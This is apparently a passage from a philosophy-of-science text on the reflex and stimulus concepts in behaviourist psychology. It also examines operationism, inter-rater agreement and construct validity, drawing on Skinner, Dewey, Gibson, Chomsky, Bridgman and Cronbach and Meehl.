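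Goldstein took nearly the same facts as a reason to reject the simple reflex, while Skinner used them to free the concept from any claim about hidden mechanisms. Skinner kept the claim that behaviour is lawful and expressed it in two formulas. The first is *R* = *f*(*S*), where the response *R* is a function of the stimulus *S*. But the response gets weaker if an experimenter repeats the same stimulus at short intervals, so the second formula, *R* = *f*(*S*, *A*), adds a third variable. In this example *A* is the number of repetitions, and physiologists call the weakening reflex fatigue. Skinner hoped to treat conditioning, emotion and drives such as hunger in the same way.

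Chirimuuta shows that, under Skinner's redefinition, calling something a reflex means only that two events occur together under stated conditions, so evidence that no fixed reflex exists in nature cannot refute it. In a review written with his teacher W. J. Crozier, Skinner added that the reflex was no less legitimate than the electron or the gene, which scientists also know only through certain operations. This view belongs to operationism, a doctrine that ties the meaning of every scientific concept to a procedure. A reflex defined this way is objective in the sense that anyone can check it, but Skinner openly gives up the claim that it marks a division that exists whether or not anyone describes it.

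In a later remark, reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation in *Recent Issues. Chapter 12* (2019), Skinner recalls having argued in 1935 that nobody could observe a reflex on a given occasion. A single kick is a datum in Bogen and Woodward's sense, and it takes many kicks to support a claim about a reflex. But a chemist who averages readings to find the melting point of lead expects a different thermometer to give the same result, whereas Skinner thought that studying the flexion reflex by a different method might well yield a different reflex.

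Skinner's definition is safer, but it removes the content from Loeb and Pavlov's bold claim about what behaviour is made of. He closes by remarking that it is hard to find any aspect of behaviour that a law of one of his two forms could not describe. This is probably true, since *A* can stand for hunger, emotion or a history of conditioning, but then it means only that behaviour depends on stimuli and circumstances, and Goldstein would have agreed. The third variable could also become the kind of refuge that Merleau-Ponty complained about. Skinner guards against this by requiring *A* to be a condition of the experiment, such as the passage of time, that someone can record before the response fails.

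### Whether the simplification worked in practice

The objection about artificial conditions still stands, because a correlation may hold only in the laboratory. Chirimuuta thinks the objection does not apply if the researcher never wanted to understand animals in their natural state. Loeb wanted to control living processes, and John Watson, the founder of behaviourism, adopted that aim when he declared in 1913 that psychology should predict and control behaviour. From an engineer's point of view, producing simple responses that do not occur in nature is acceptable as long as they are useful.

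Chirimuuta therefore judges the programme by its usefulness and finds that it failed by that standard too. Skinner wrote in 1947 that the task was to extend the practices of an experimental science "to the world at large". Two of his former assistants, Keller and Marian Breland, tried to do this commercially, training animals of many species to perform in displays. In 1961 they reported that the animals often failed to learn simple rewarded actions because instinctive behaviour interfered. They concluded that nobody could do animal psychology without studying how each species lives in its own environment.

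The Brelands' results are good evidence against Skinner's broader ambitions, but less clearly against the reflex. They used operant conditioning, which rewards behaviour that no identifiable stimulus sets off, and by then Skinner had stopped describing such behaviour as reflex. In 1931 he had said that the principle of the reflex was adequate for describing behaviour, but in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, a later article for *American Scientist*, he says that for operant behaviour "the reflex pattern will not suffice at all". This change of view counts against the reflex more directly than the Brelands' results do.

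It is uncertain how much the critics contributed to the theory's decline. Chirimuuta leaves the question to further historical research and notes that computation replaced the reflex as a way to simplify the brain in the middle of the century.

### Canguilhem's history of the concept

The general theory is gone, but doctors still test the knee jerk, and physiologists still write about reflexes. The French philosopher and historian Georges Canguilhem thought a concept could outlive a theory in this way, and his 1955 book on the formation of the reflex concept is largely an argument for distinguishing concepts from theories.

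Historians had usually traced the reflex to René Descartes, who compared the body to a machine. Canguilhem thought they had confused Descartes's mechanical theory of movement with the concept of a reflex, which Descartes lacked. In Descartes's model, the sense organ pulls a thread inside the nerve. The thread opens a valve in the brain, and a fluid called animal spirits flows down the nerve to the muscle. Nothing is reflected back, because the inward pull and the outward flow are different things. Canguilhem found the idea of reflection in Thomas Willis, an English physician of the same century. Willis compared the animal spirits to light and supposed that they could run along the nerves in both directions, so that an impression could reach the brain and rebound towards the muscles, where the spirits exploded like gunpowder. Mechanists thus took over a concept that began in a theory of fiery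 spirits, which no later physiologist would accept.

Skinner also denied that Descartes influenced the later history, and compared the thread in Descartes's account to a bell rope. He thought Descartes had copied the arrangement from the royal fountains, where visitors who stepped on certain tiles set off moving statues of Diana and Neptune. Skinner gave the credit to Whytt instead, for stating that a muscle may contract when something stimulates a distant part of the body. Whytt believed a non-physical "sentient principle" carried the influence. Hall later replaced this principle with a property of the nerves, and Sherrington attributed many features of reflexes to the junctions between nerve cells. The observation that the pupil narrows in bright light remained the same throughout these changes in explanation.

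If Canguilhem is right, the history of the reflex counts against Kuhn and Feyerabend's strong view about meaning. On that view, the meaning of "reflex" should have changed with each new theory of the nerves, so Whytt and Hall would not have been talking about the same thing. Yet they plainly could disagree about what caused the same reaction. Similarly, Lavoisier kept using Priestley's test for air after giving up phlogiston.

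The history counts less against the weaker claim that a concept depends on some theory or other. Canguilhem and Skinner disagree about who first had the concept, because Canguilhem looks for the idea of a rebound and Skinner for a correlation between separate events. Whether the concept survived therefore depends partly on what one counts as the concept. Its boundaries have never been settled either. Prochazka and colleagues (2000) asked whether "reflex" and "voluntary" are useful scientific terms, and the five of them gave quite different analyses. The correlations survived the changes of theory because people could check them without taking a position on animal spirits or synapses. The idea that these correlations were the elements of behaviour, which had always depended on theory, did not survive.

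Every version of the reflex concept from Willis to Skinner assumes that an observer can say where the stimulus ends and the response begins. The American philosopher John Dewey attacked this assumption in 1896, when the reflex programme was only getting started.

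## What counts as a stimulus

An experimenter switches on a lamp for half a second, and a pigeon facing it pecks at a disc. We might call the flash the stimulus and the peck the response, but "the flash" could mean the lamp, the light that reaches the pigeon's eye, the change this light causes in the eye's receptor cells, or whichever feature of the light the pigeon is responding to.

The word "stimulus" can refer to an object, the energy that reaches the receptors, the effect on the receptors, or the kind of event an animal has learned to respond to. A change in an experiment can affect some of these and not others. Moving a small lamp twice as far away doesn't change the lamp but cuts the light at the eye to about a quarter. The same light has a stronger effect on receptors that have adapted to the dark than on receptors that have just been in daylight. A red flash and a green one get the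 same response from a pigeon that has learned to peck whenever a light comes on, but different responses from one that has learned to peck only at red. Whether two trials presented the same stimulus, and so whether the second repeated the first, therefore depends on which sense of the word is meant.

Everyone in the laboratory can agree that the lamp was on for half a second, but their agreement doesn't settle the matter, because they would agree on it whichever answer they preferred. (Neuroscientists face a similar choice between near and distant causes when they say what a neuron represents.)

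### Dewey's child and candle

In *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), Dewey raised a more basic problem than where in this chain the stimulus lies. His example, which psychologists already knew from William James, is a child who sees a candle, reaches for it, burns a finger and pulls the hand back. On the usual account, the sensation of light is a stimulus and the reaching is the response, then the burn is a second stimulus and the withdrawal is its response. Dewey accepts this as a rough practical description, but he thinks it misdescribes every stage.

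The episode begins with looking, not with a sensation of light. Looking already involves movements of the body, the head and the eye muscles, which help to determine what the child sees. Seeing then both sets off the reaching and guides it throughout. The child has to keep looking at the candle for the hand to find it, and if the eye wanders, the arm takes up another task. The burn is not a wholly new event either. The child can learn from it only because the pain becomes connected with the sight and the reach that led to it. From then on, the child sees a light that means pain on contact. Dewey says that the response is not merely *to* the stimulus but *into* it, since it changes what the stimulus is for the child. He concludes that the process is a circuit, and that psychologists had cut out one arc of it and treated the arc as the whole.

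Dewey makes the same argument about a sudden loud noise, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin had analysed as a sound, then attention, then flight. Dewey replies that the noise is a different experience for someone reading a book, hunting, doing a chemical experiment or keeping watch in a dark place on a lonely night. What the person was doing beforehand therefore helps make the noise the stimulus it is. Hearing also requires a certain posture of the head and tension in the muscles of the ear, so it is partly motor from the start.

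Dewey concludes from these cases that "stimulus" and "response" name roles within one act, not two kinds of event. In purely physical terms, the episode is a continuous redistribution of matter in motion, like a burning log or a falling house, and nothing in it is marked off as a stimulus. People pick out one part as stimulus and another as response only when they regard the sequence as serving some end. When a hen sits on eggs or a person walks across a floor, the sequence runs smoothly, and an onlooker can assign the roles. Dewey adds that his argument does not depend on whether the end is real, since one could describe a harvesting machine in the same way.

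The distinction matters most to the child when the sequence breaks down. Suppose that reaching for bright things has sometimes led to play, sometimes to food and sometimes to a burn. The child now hesitates, because whether to reach depends on what sort of light this is. George Herbert Mead (1900), in *Suggestions Toward A Theory of the Philosophical Disciplines*, restated the case as a conflict between two tendencies to act. The sensation of light then attracts attention as a problem to solve. Dewey thinks that the child experiences a sensation as something separate from a movement only at this point. In his view, psychologists go wrong when they assume that this distinction was there from the beginning.

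Dewey is writing mostly about conscious experience, and he says so. He allows that "sound" can also mean a physical event or a shock to the nerves, and in that sense the noise does come first. When a doctor taps a patient's tendon with a hammer, the leg's response plays no part in producing the tap. Dewey's argument is much stronger for an animal that can move about, because its own movements determine what reaches its receptors a moment later. Pavlov's harness and isolation chamber removed most of this feedback, which may be one reason stimulus and response looked so separate in his laboratory.

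An event's role also need not depend on the observer. "Predator" and "prey" are roles, and the same fish can be both, but which fish ate which is a matter of fact. Dewey sometimes suggests that an event's role depends on a "shift of interest", and in his example of the machine the interest must be the onlooker's. In his example of the hesitating child, though, the child has a problem whether or not a psychologist is watching. Dewey gives good reasons to think that nobody can identify a stimulus by examining the event alone, but he does not show that there is no fact about which events play that role.

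### Gibson's survey

Psychologists went on treating the stimulus as a separate event, and by the middle of the twentieth century the word was in every textbook. James Gibson, an American psychologist who studied vision, wanted to know what his colleagues meant by it. For *The Concept of the Stimulus in Psychology* (1960), he collected statements about the stimulus from the books that psychologists were then writing and set conflicting ones against each other. The method could not show how common each view was, but it could show that there was no agreed definition. Gibson found disagreement on eight questions:

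1. Does a stimulus motivate an animal, or does it only trigger a response?
2. Is a stimulus enough by itself to cause a response?
3. Must a definition of the stimulus leave out the response it produces?
4. Do stimuli exist in the environment, or only at the receptors?
5. When is a pattern one stimulus, and when is it several?
6. When is a sequence one stimulus, and when is it several?
7. How should a scientist describe the structure of a stimulus?
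8. Do stimuli carry information about the things they come from?

The fourth question is whether the lamp itself is a stimulus. Fred Keller and William Schoenfeld, who wrote a widely used behaviourist textbook in 1950, called a stimulus "a part, or change in a part, of the environment". By this definition, the lamp is a stimulus. Other writers reserved the word for energy that excites a receptor, in which case the lamp is only the source of a stimulus, and light that misses the eye is not a stimulus. Some psychologists kept both meanings, calling the distant object the "distal" stimulus and the energy at the sense organ the "proximal" stimulus. These terms are clear enough if people say which they mean, but they must still decide which of the two to relate to behaviour, and a law that holds for one may fail for the other.

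The third question matters most for whether psychology has any laws of stimulus and response. If "stimulus" means whatever produced the peck, then saying that a stimulus produced the peck is true but uninformative. To predict the peck, a scientist has to identify the stimulus before the peck happens, for example by wavelength and intensity. But a physical description contains far more than the animal uses, and nothing in physics indicates which parts matter. S. S. Stevens, who studied the measurement of sensation, therefore argued in 1951 that a complete definition of the stimulus for a response would have to specify every change in the environment that leaves the response the same, so on his view nobody can finish defining the stimulus until they have studied the response.

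Patterns and sequences raise the question of how to count stimuli. A tune played in a higher key may share no notes with the original, yet listeners recognise it at once. If each note is a stimulus, the two performances have no stimulus in common, so the listeners must be responding to relations between the notes. Even the half-second flash is hard to count. Some cells in the eye respond when a light comes on and others when it goes off, so the experimenter's single stimulus could be two events for the animal.

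Gibson proposed separating what is available to an animal from what affects it. Light, sound and odour fill the space around an animal whether or not it responds to them. He called this energy potential stimulation, and held that scientists could describe it without mentioning any response. A potential stimulus becomes effective when it excites an animal's receptors. In the flash example, the lamp is a source, the light at the pigeon's eye is a potential stimulus, and the change in the receptor is an effect of stimulation. Gibson also thought that psychologists had described potential stimuli too simply, as points of light with a certain colour and brightness. Light reflected from a gravel path has a texture that gets finer with distance, and this gradient depends lawfully on the slope of the ground. Such a pattern can itself be a stimulus, and it carries information about its source.

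This answers the third and fourth questions. An experimenter can measure the light at a given place before any animal arrives, so the description is independent of the response that a theory is supposed to predict. But the light at any one point contains indefinitely many patterns, and to find out which of them the pigeon uses, the experimenter still has to change one pattern at a time and watch the pigeon. Gibson removed the response from the definition of a stimulus, but experimenters still need it to find out which potential stimulus was effective. In his last book, *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he distinguished stimulation, which excites receptors, from the information available in the structure of the light.

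### Skinner's classes

Skinner had given nearly the opposite answer in a 1935 paper, *The Generic Nature of the Concepts of Stimulus and Response*, where he argued that one has to define stimulus and response together. He restated the argument in *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938), republished by the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2016).

Skinner thought that describing a single event was only a technical difficulty, because a scientist with good enough instruments could record everything about one shock and one movement of the leg. But a science that predicts behaviour needs a unit that occurs more than once, and no two shocks or movements are exactly alike. Physiologists had dealt with this "by main force", restricting the animal surgically and the stimulus mechanically until each trial closely resembled the last. Skinner had defined the reflex in 1931 as an observed correlation, and he objected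 that their method made the unit depend on which properties the experimenter chose to hold constant.

His solution is to treat the stimulus and the response as classes of events. In the flexion reflex, the shock can land anywhere within a fairly wide area, and other noxious stimuli work too. The leg may also bend in various directions. It matters only that something noxious touches the area and that the joint angle gets smaller. The reflex is a correlation between these two classes, and the scientist's problem is to find the properties that define them.

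An experimenter could invent any number of classes, so Skinner needs a way to rule out the bad ones. He imagines someone who proposes a reflex in which the animal's centre of gravity moves north. Anyone with a compass could check whether a movement belongs to this class, but being publicly checkable isn't enough to make the class useful. It lumps together unrelated activities, and no small group of stimuli produces them all. Flexions, by contrast, share a few kinds of stimulus.

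A correlation still leaves some freedom in how to define the class. "Flexion" goes with a large area of skin, and "flexion in this direction" goes with a smaller one, so both pass the test. Skinner therefore also requires that changes in the strength of a response follow a smooth curve. Strength changes, for example, when a reflex tires through repetition, or when a rat gradually stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food. The curve will be ragged if the experimenter has lumped together events that do not belong together, and it becomes smoother as the definition gets narrower. Skinner's main claim is that the curve becomes about as smooth as it will get well before the experimenter has fixed every detail, and he sets the boundary of the class at that point.

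Skinner's best case is lever pressing. A rat can push a lever down in indefinitely many ways. Skinner counted them all as presses, and the rate of pressing changed in an orderly way. If he had counted only presses of one special kind, he would have left out many of these events, and the curve of the rate would have been less regular. He concludes that the set of properties defining "pressing a lever" is "uniquely determined", since adding or removing a property would make the result less orderly.

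For the flash, this means changing the lamp's position, colour, brightness and other properties one at a time, and seeing which changes disturb the pigeon's orderly pecking. The properties that make no difference are not part of the stimulus. Whether the stimulus is "really" at the lamp, at the receptor or somewhere in between depends on which description gives the best regularities.

Skinner applied the same rule to everyday words. Suppose a child hides on meeting a dog, and someone calls the dog the stimulus and hiding the response. Neither word picks out a definite set of forces or movements, and Skinner will not accept the terms until someone has shown which properties put an event in each class. He generalizes the rule in a passage of the 1935 paper reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 34* (2024), where he says that no property validly defines a class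 "until its experimental reality has been demonstrated". An experimenter may get consistent results with a word like "hiding" by always applying it to the same sort of event, but according to another extract in the same chapter, the problem will show when someone with different "private defining properties" repeats the work. Skinner thought popular words do so well with dogs because people and dogs react to similar things, so an experimenter's first guess about what a dog is responding to is often right. A first guess about an ant or an amoeba is much less likely to be right.

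### Whose lines of fracture?

Skinner introduces this by saying that science must respect the "natural lines of fracture" along which behaviour and environment break. The phrase suggests that his classes mark divisions that exist whether or not anyone describes them, which is surprising because in 1931 he had held that there is no flexion reflex apart from the observations.

The smoothness test gives some support to this because it could have failed. Choosing a definition does not guarantee an orderly curve, and most definitions do not produce one. The test resembles Millikan's oil-drop experiment, where the assumption of equal charges guided the work but did not determine the result.

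But Skinner's evidence supports less than his wording suggests. He admits he could not yet demonstrate the effect for reflexes, because their curves were not regular enough, so the argument rests mainly on lever pressing. Even there the boundary is not sharp. Whether the rat presses in the light or in the dark makes some difference to how the pressing later dies away, and a few presses are so odd that they do not fully count. Tiring a flexion reflex by stimulating one spot does not completely tire it for another spot, and Skinner accepts that one may then speak of two reflexes. He also used the same lever from one experiment to the next, which he says was apparently necessary to get a consistent result.

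The more serious difficulty is that the apparatus had already determined which movements counted as the same response. Skinner notes that a learned response of this kind is defined by the property on which the reward depends. The food arrived whenever the lever went down, however the rat moved it, so all presses were equivalent for getting food. If the food had depended on using certain muscles, he says, the class would have changed accordingly. The rat's behaviour did come to follow the boundary, and that is a discovery about rats. But the experimenter chose where to put the boundary, and there may be no such boundary outside the box. The psychologist Staddon (2020) warns more generally that when experimenters adjust a procedure by trial and error until it gives simple, repeatable effects, those effects may owe more to the procedure than to the animal. This is a particular risk for anyone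 who takes orderly data as the sign of a real unit.

*The etymology of basic concepts in the experimental analysis of behavior* (Dinsmoor, 2004) traces "stimulus" and "response" to Pavlov's work on dogs and finds that their meanings changed substantially. For Pavlov, a stimulus set off a reflex. In Skinner's experiments, a light could merely signal that pressing the lever would now be rewarded, and he called the light a stimulus although it did not force the rat to do anything.

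### Chomsky's dilemma

In 1957 Skinner published *Verbal Behavior*, in which he used this vocabulary to explain how people speak. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), the linguist Noam Chomsky accepted that the terms were well enough defined when applied to a rat and a bar, and that they had led to interesting results there. But he questioned what they could mean anywhere else, and argued that a psychologist has only two options.

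If psychologists call any physical event that reaches an animal a stimulus, and anything the animal does a response, then nobody has shown that behaviour is lawful. Most such events have no regular effect on the animal, and what it does depends heavily on attention, mood, will and other things that psychologists cannot yet define. Chomsky did not think it shameful for a young science to admit this.

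The alternative is to reserve "stimulus" and "response" for events that have a lawful relation to each other, as Skinner did in 1938. Then stimuli and responses are lawfully related by definition, but most of what animals and people do no longer counts as behaviour. Chomsky accused Skinner of using the narrow meaning to show that his system was scientific and the broad one to show that it covered everything.

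In the best-known example, a viewer looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner held that "extremely subtle properties" of the painting control this response. Chomsky points out that the viewer might have said that it clashes with the wallpaper, that it is hanging too low, that it is hideous, or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner could only reply that some other property of the painting controlled each of these responses. If someone looks at a red chair and says "red", the stimulus is its redness, and if they say "chair", it is whatever makes it a chair. There are as many properties as there are descriptions, so one can always be found to match the response. "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response", Chomsky writes, so the stimulus cannot be used to predict the response. It is also no longer part of the outside world, because the experimenter has inferred it from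 what the speaker said, much as an ordinary person infers what someone noticed or was thinking about.

Skinner describes a proper noun as a response under the control of a particular person or thing. Chomsky answers that he has often said "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without ever having been stimulated by either. Skinner also says that an envoy who reports on events abroad after returning home is under the "remote" control of those events. A stimulus in this sense need not reach the speaker's senses at the time of the response, so Chomsky thinks "control" here just means "refer to". He also complains that Skinner gives no way to count verbal responses. In Skinner's box, a switch records each press, but nothing comparable marks where one unit of speech ends and the next begins.

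The second half of Chomsky's dilemma is slightly overstated. Anything that qualifies as a stimulus in the narrow sense is lawfully related to some response by definition, but Skinner still had to find out whether anything qualifies, whether lever pressing does, and what shape the curve has. Chomsky is right, though, that Skinner cannot use these findings as evidence that behaviour in general is lawful, because the definition excludes in advance the cases that would count against it.

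### MacCorquodale's reply

When Chomsky reprinted the review in 1967, he remarked that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer it. The psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale did so three years later in *On Chomsky's review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1970). He argued that Skinner had offered a hypothesis that the same kinds of variable which control an animal's behaviour in the laboratory also control speech. Skinner had not yet tested this hypothesis on speech, but it still had content, and a scientist may reasonably try principles that have worked elsewhere before inventing new ones.

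MacCorquodale also thought that Chomsky had misunderstood stimulus control by treating the painting as though it alone had to explain the remark. What a viewer says also depends on who is listening, what the listener has just asked and what the viewer has learned to say. If a friend asks which country the painter came from, the viewer becomes much more likely to say "Dutch" and much less likely to mention the camping trip. An observer can note these circumstances before the viewer speaks.

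This is a fair answer to the charge that nobody could ever identify the stimulus in advance. An experimenter could ask a viewer to name the school of several hundred paintings, work out which features go with the answer "Dutch", then alter those features in new paintings and predict the answers. If the predictions succeed, the subtle properties are as real as the class of lever presses. The claim about control is not empty, because it would be false if no set of features predicted the answers.

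However, the defence succeeds only by giving up what Chomsky was attacking. Until someone has run such a test, saying that a property of the painting controlled the remark is a guess at its cause, and the technical term makes the guess no more objective than saying that the viewer noticed something Dutch about it. Skinner's own rule from 1935 supports Chomsky. If "dog" and "hiding" are inadmissible until experiments have established the classes, then whatever in a painting makes people say "Dutch" is inadmissible too, and the stimulus for "Remember our camping trip last summer?" is even more plainly so.

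## Whether public procedures make a concept objective

Skinner and Chomsky agreed about very little, but if they had watched the same rat and counted its lever presses, they would have got the same number. Many scientists think a concept needs no more objectivity than this. They argue that if people who reject each other's theories can follow the same procedure and get the same answer, the answer cannot depend on the theories they disagree about.

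This argument is better than a general appeal to agreement, because a shared theory cannot explain why Priestley and Lavoisier read the same water level. It only requires that the procedure not depend on the disputed theory, as does Kosso's reply to the charge of circularity. It also suits an early-stage science, where researchers can agree on a procedure long before they agree on a theory.

But Priestley and Lavoisier agreed on the reading and still disagreed about what it measured. One way to close this gap in the argument is to say that a concept is just the procedure for applying it.

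### Bridgman's many lengths

The American physicist Percy Bridgman took this view in the 1920s. He studied matter under extreme pressure and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. No known gauge worked at such pressures, so he had to keep finding new ways to measure them. Einstein's theory of relativity had also shaken him. Einstein asked how an observer would find out whether two distant events happen at the same time, and showed that the answer depends on how the observer is moving. Physicists had assumed it was the same for everyone. Bridgman thought they could have been ready for this if they had examined what they do when they judge two events to be simultaneous.

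Bridgman (1927) wrote in *The Logic of Modern Physics* that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His main example is length. To measure a house lot, someone lays a rod end to end along the ground and counts the repetitions. A surveyor with a larger piece of land measures only one line this way, then sights distant points from its two ends and calculates the other distances from the angles. The surveyor has to assume that light travels in straight lines and that its geometry is Euclidean. Bridgman says that because the operations differ, the surveyor has a different concept, "optical" rather than "tactual" length, which strictly should have its own name. People use one name for both because nobody has found a numerical difference between them.

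Measuring smaller lengths requires more theory. Physicists calculated the spacing of atoms in a crystal by putting X-ray data into an equation from the wave theory of light. They calculated the diameter of the electron, about 10⁻¹³ centimetres, from the equations of electrodynamics. Bridgman noticed that physicists therefore could not test those equations at that scale, because the test requires lengths and the only lengths available come from the equations. By writing down where the diameter came from, he had found a real case of the circularity that Hanson and Kuhn later made famous.

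The best thing about operational definitions is that their procedures are public and repeatable, but this doesn't guarantee that a concept is objective. Any two physicists could have put the same data into the same equations and got the same diameter, even though the procedure assumed the theory that physicists wanted to test.

### Agreement by retreat

Psychologists took up Bridgman's idea more eagerly than physicists did. In two papers of 1935, S. S. Stevens urged them to define all their concepts by public, repeatable operations, and promised "the revolution that will put an end to the possibility of revolutions". In *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, Verhaegh uses letters and drafts to show that Stevens's teacher, Edwin Boring, did much to shape this language. Stevens held that the basic operation in any science is discrimination, which means telling one thing from another. His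 fellow student Douglas McGregor explained how this covers physics too. An object is 10 centimetres long if, under specified conditions, an observer can detect no difference in length between it and 10 centimetres of the scale. Similarly, a psychologist can study colour vision by recording which colours a person can tell apart, without asking what the colours look like to them.

*Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992) also describes Stevens's advice, taken from a 1939 paper, that observers who disagree should look for a more basic description they can agree on. If two people cannot agree whether a third is angry, they may still agree that he is behaving violently, or at least that his movements are swift and sudden. As a last resort, they can ask whether he moved at all. Stevens expected researchers to agree well before that point.

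Each of these descriptions is easier to agree on because it leaves out something in dispute, which may be what the researcher wanted to know. Two observers who agree that a man moved suddenly have learned very little about anger. Skinner accepted a similar loss when he reduced the reflex to an observed correlation.

Hempel required less than Bridgman did. In a 1958 definition quoted in *The Terminal Obsession* (2025), he calls a term observational if people can decide by direct observation, under suitable circumstances, whether it applies. This definition describes how people apply a term, and it allows the term to mean more than that.

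Even simple observations of this kind can go wrong, as astronomers found when they timed stars crossing the lines in a telescope's field of view. Nevil Maskelyne, the British Astronomer Royal, noticed that his assistant consistently reported times 0.5 to 0.8 seconds later than his own. In the 1820s Friedrich Bessel recognised that even careful observers can differ in this way. Astronomers began to correct for the difference, which they called the personal equation. At first they could measure only the difference between two observers, so the correction made the observers agree but did not show which of them was late. In 1887 a later Astronomer Royal, William Christie, described a device with artificial stars whose true crossing times astronomers could determine. They could then measure each observer's own error by comparing his times with the true ones.

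### One hundred trials

Researchers who sort behaviour into categories usually report how well their raters agree. Suppose two raters watch 100 recordings of an animal and mark whether each one shows a reflex.

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: yes** | 45 | 5 |
| **Rater A: no** | 5 | 45 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 trials, so their raw agreement is 0.90. But they would sometimes agree even if they were guessing. Each rater says "yes" half the time. If they did so independently, both would say "yes" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the trials and both would say "no" on another 0.25, which makes 0.50 by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

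κ = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

The correction matters because two raters can agree often just by saying "yes" to nearly everything. Suppose both raters had said "yes" on 90 trials and split on the other ten, with each saying "yes" alone on five. Raw agreement would still be 0.90. But each rater would have said "yes" 95 times, so chance agreement would be 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa would be about −0.05.

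Researchers generally regard a kappa of 0.80 as good. But the formula uses only the four numbers in the table, so if those stay the same, kappa is still 0.80 when we replace "reflex" with "fear" or "deliberate movement". The raters need not even mean the same thing by the label. One may take "yes" to mean that there is a mechanism in the spinal cord, while the other, like Pflüger, takes it to mean that there is a mind there.

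The formula doesn't include the right answers either, so agreement guarantees almost nothing about accuracy. If every trial has a right answer, exactly one rater is wrong on each of the ten trials where they disagree. On the other 90, they are either both right or both wrong. So between 10 and 190 of the 200 judgments are wrong, and the raters' average accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Disagreement is still worth measuring because it limits how accurate the raters can be.

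Two raters could make the same mistake 90 times because researchers try to make raters consistent, often by training them from the same manual. If the rule in the manual is to write "reflex" whenever the leg moves within half a second of a tap, the raters will agree very well, and any fault in the rule will appear in both sets of labels.

### A separate concept for every procedure

A strict follower of the early Bridgman would deny that the rule could be faulty. If "reflex" means whatever the rule picks out, raters who follow it correctly are right by definition. Boring had taken a similar view in 1923, when he wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". The philosopher Donald Gillies objects that if a method of measurement defines the concept, the method is automatically valid, and nobody can sensibly ask whether it is a good one.

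The strict view also produces far too many concepts. L. J. Russell complained in 1928 that if a ruler and a surveyor's triangle measure different things, it means nothing when they give the same length, just as it means nothing when a thermometer in someone's mouth and a ruler on their chest both read 37. And if a change of method creates a new concept, it is hard to see why a change of ruler doesn't. In 1966 Hempel argued that this would leave science with endless concepts of length and temperature, when one of its aims is a simple, unified account. He compared concepts to knots in a network whose threads are laws. As scientists find more laws, they often have good reason to change the procedure they started with. Anyone who treats the first procedure as the definition has to say that the scientists are then measuring something else.

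Bridgman had a reasonable answer to part of this. He thought physicists had got into trouble by assuming that one word stood for one thing. He wanted them to demonstrate it, at minimum by showing that two procedures give the same numbers wherever both can be used. Depression researchers should have done this before treating rating scales that share few symptoms as interchangeable.

Still, the answer weakens the original doctrine. If matching numbers are evidence that two procedures measure one thing, that thing cannot simply be either procedure. *Operationism again* likewise argues that trying to rescue operationism by using several measurements of the same concept makes sense only if the concept is somehow separate from the operations. Bridgman later conceded that his remark about meaning went too far when taken out of context.

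Operationists never agreed on whether a construct defined by two different operations is one construct or two. The *Psychological Review* put the question to six contributors in 1945. In Green's summary, Boring thought it could be one construct if someone had established that the operations were equivalent, while Bridgman thought it was never safe to assume so.

### When everyone agrees on the wrong thing

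If a concept is more than its procedure, a procedure can fail to measure the concept it is named for. In the 1930s, for example, the psychologist Edward Tolman wanted an operational definition of a rat's demand for food, so he withheld food for a certain number of hours and counted how often the rat would cross an electrified grid to reach some. Anyone could count the crossings. They increased until the rat had gone 48 hours without food, stayed about the same until 96 hours, and then fell.

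If the number of crossings defines hunger, a rat that has starved for more than four days is getting less hungry. Green calls this nonsense, and he thinks the rat had reached the limit of its ability to run at 48 hours and was later too weak to keep up that level. He is surely right, but we can't tell this from the count alone. We also need to know other things about hunger, such as that an animal does not become less hungry by continuing to starve.

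Physicists have had similar trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Hans Pettersson's assistants watched a screen for faint flashes that would show that silicon and some other elements gave off particles under bombardment. They reported flashes, but Ernest Rutherford's observers, who were doing a similar experiment, did not. James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and, without telling the assistants, sometimes arranged the equipment so that no particles could reach the screen. They still reported flashes at nearly the same rate. Chadwick's check was as public as the original procedure, but it tested whether the assistants' reports depended on the particles. Comparing their reports with one another would not have tested this.

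Psychologists seldom have a switch of this kind. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) considered what they could do instead. Sometimes a test can be compared with a criterion, as when an air force checks a test for pilots against how well the recruits later fly. But hunger, anxiety and intelligence have no independent measure that everyone accepts. For tests of these, the question is construct validity, the degree to which a procedure measures the thing it is named after.

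Cronbach and Meehl's answer is close to Hempel's picture of the network. A researcher should state the laws that connect the construct to other things, then check whether the measure behaves as the laws predict. If crossings measure hunger, they should rise as the rat goes without food and fall after a meal, and rats that cross more should also put up with worse food. When a prediction fails, the measure may be bad, the supposed law may be false, or the experiment may be badly designed. This is the problem Duhem raised about testing groups of hypotheses. So checking whether a public procedure measures the right thing requires the theory that the procedure was meant to avoid, and in a young field that theory is likely to be thin and disputed.

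Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations for validating measures, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Schimmack adds that without valid measures, even replicable results are uninformative.

### Definitions as tools

A young field seems to need a theory to check its procedures, but it also needs those procedures to build the theory. In *Operationism in psychology*, the philosopher and historian Feest (2005) thinks this problem looks worse than it is because people have misread what operational definitions are for. In her view, the psychologists who offered such definitions of their terms were "partially and temporarily specifying their usage" rather than trying to state their full meaning. They were saying which observations they would take as signs of the thing they wanted to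 study. Researchers can use a definition of this sort to start an investigation, then change it in light of what they find.

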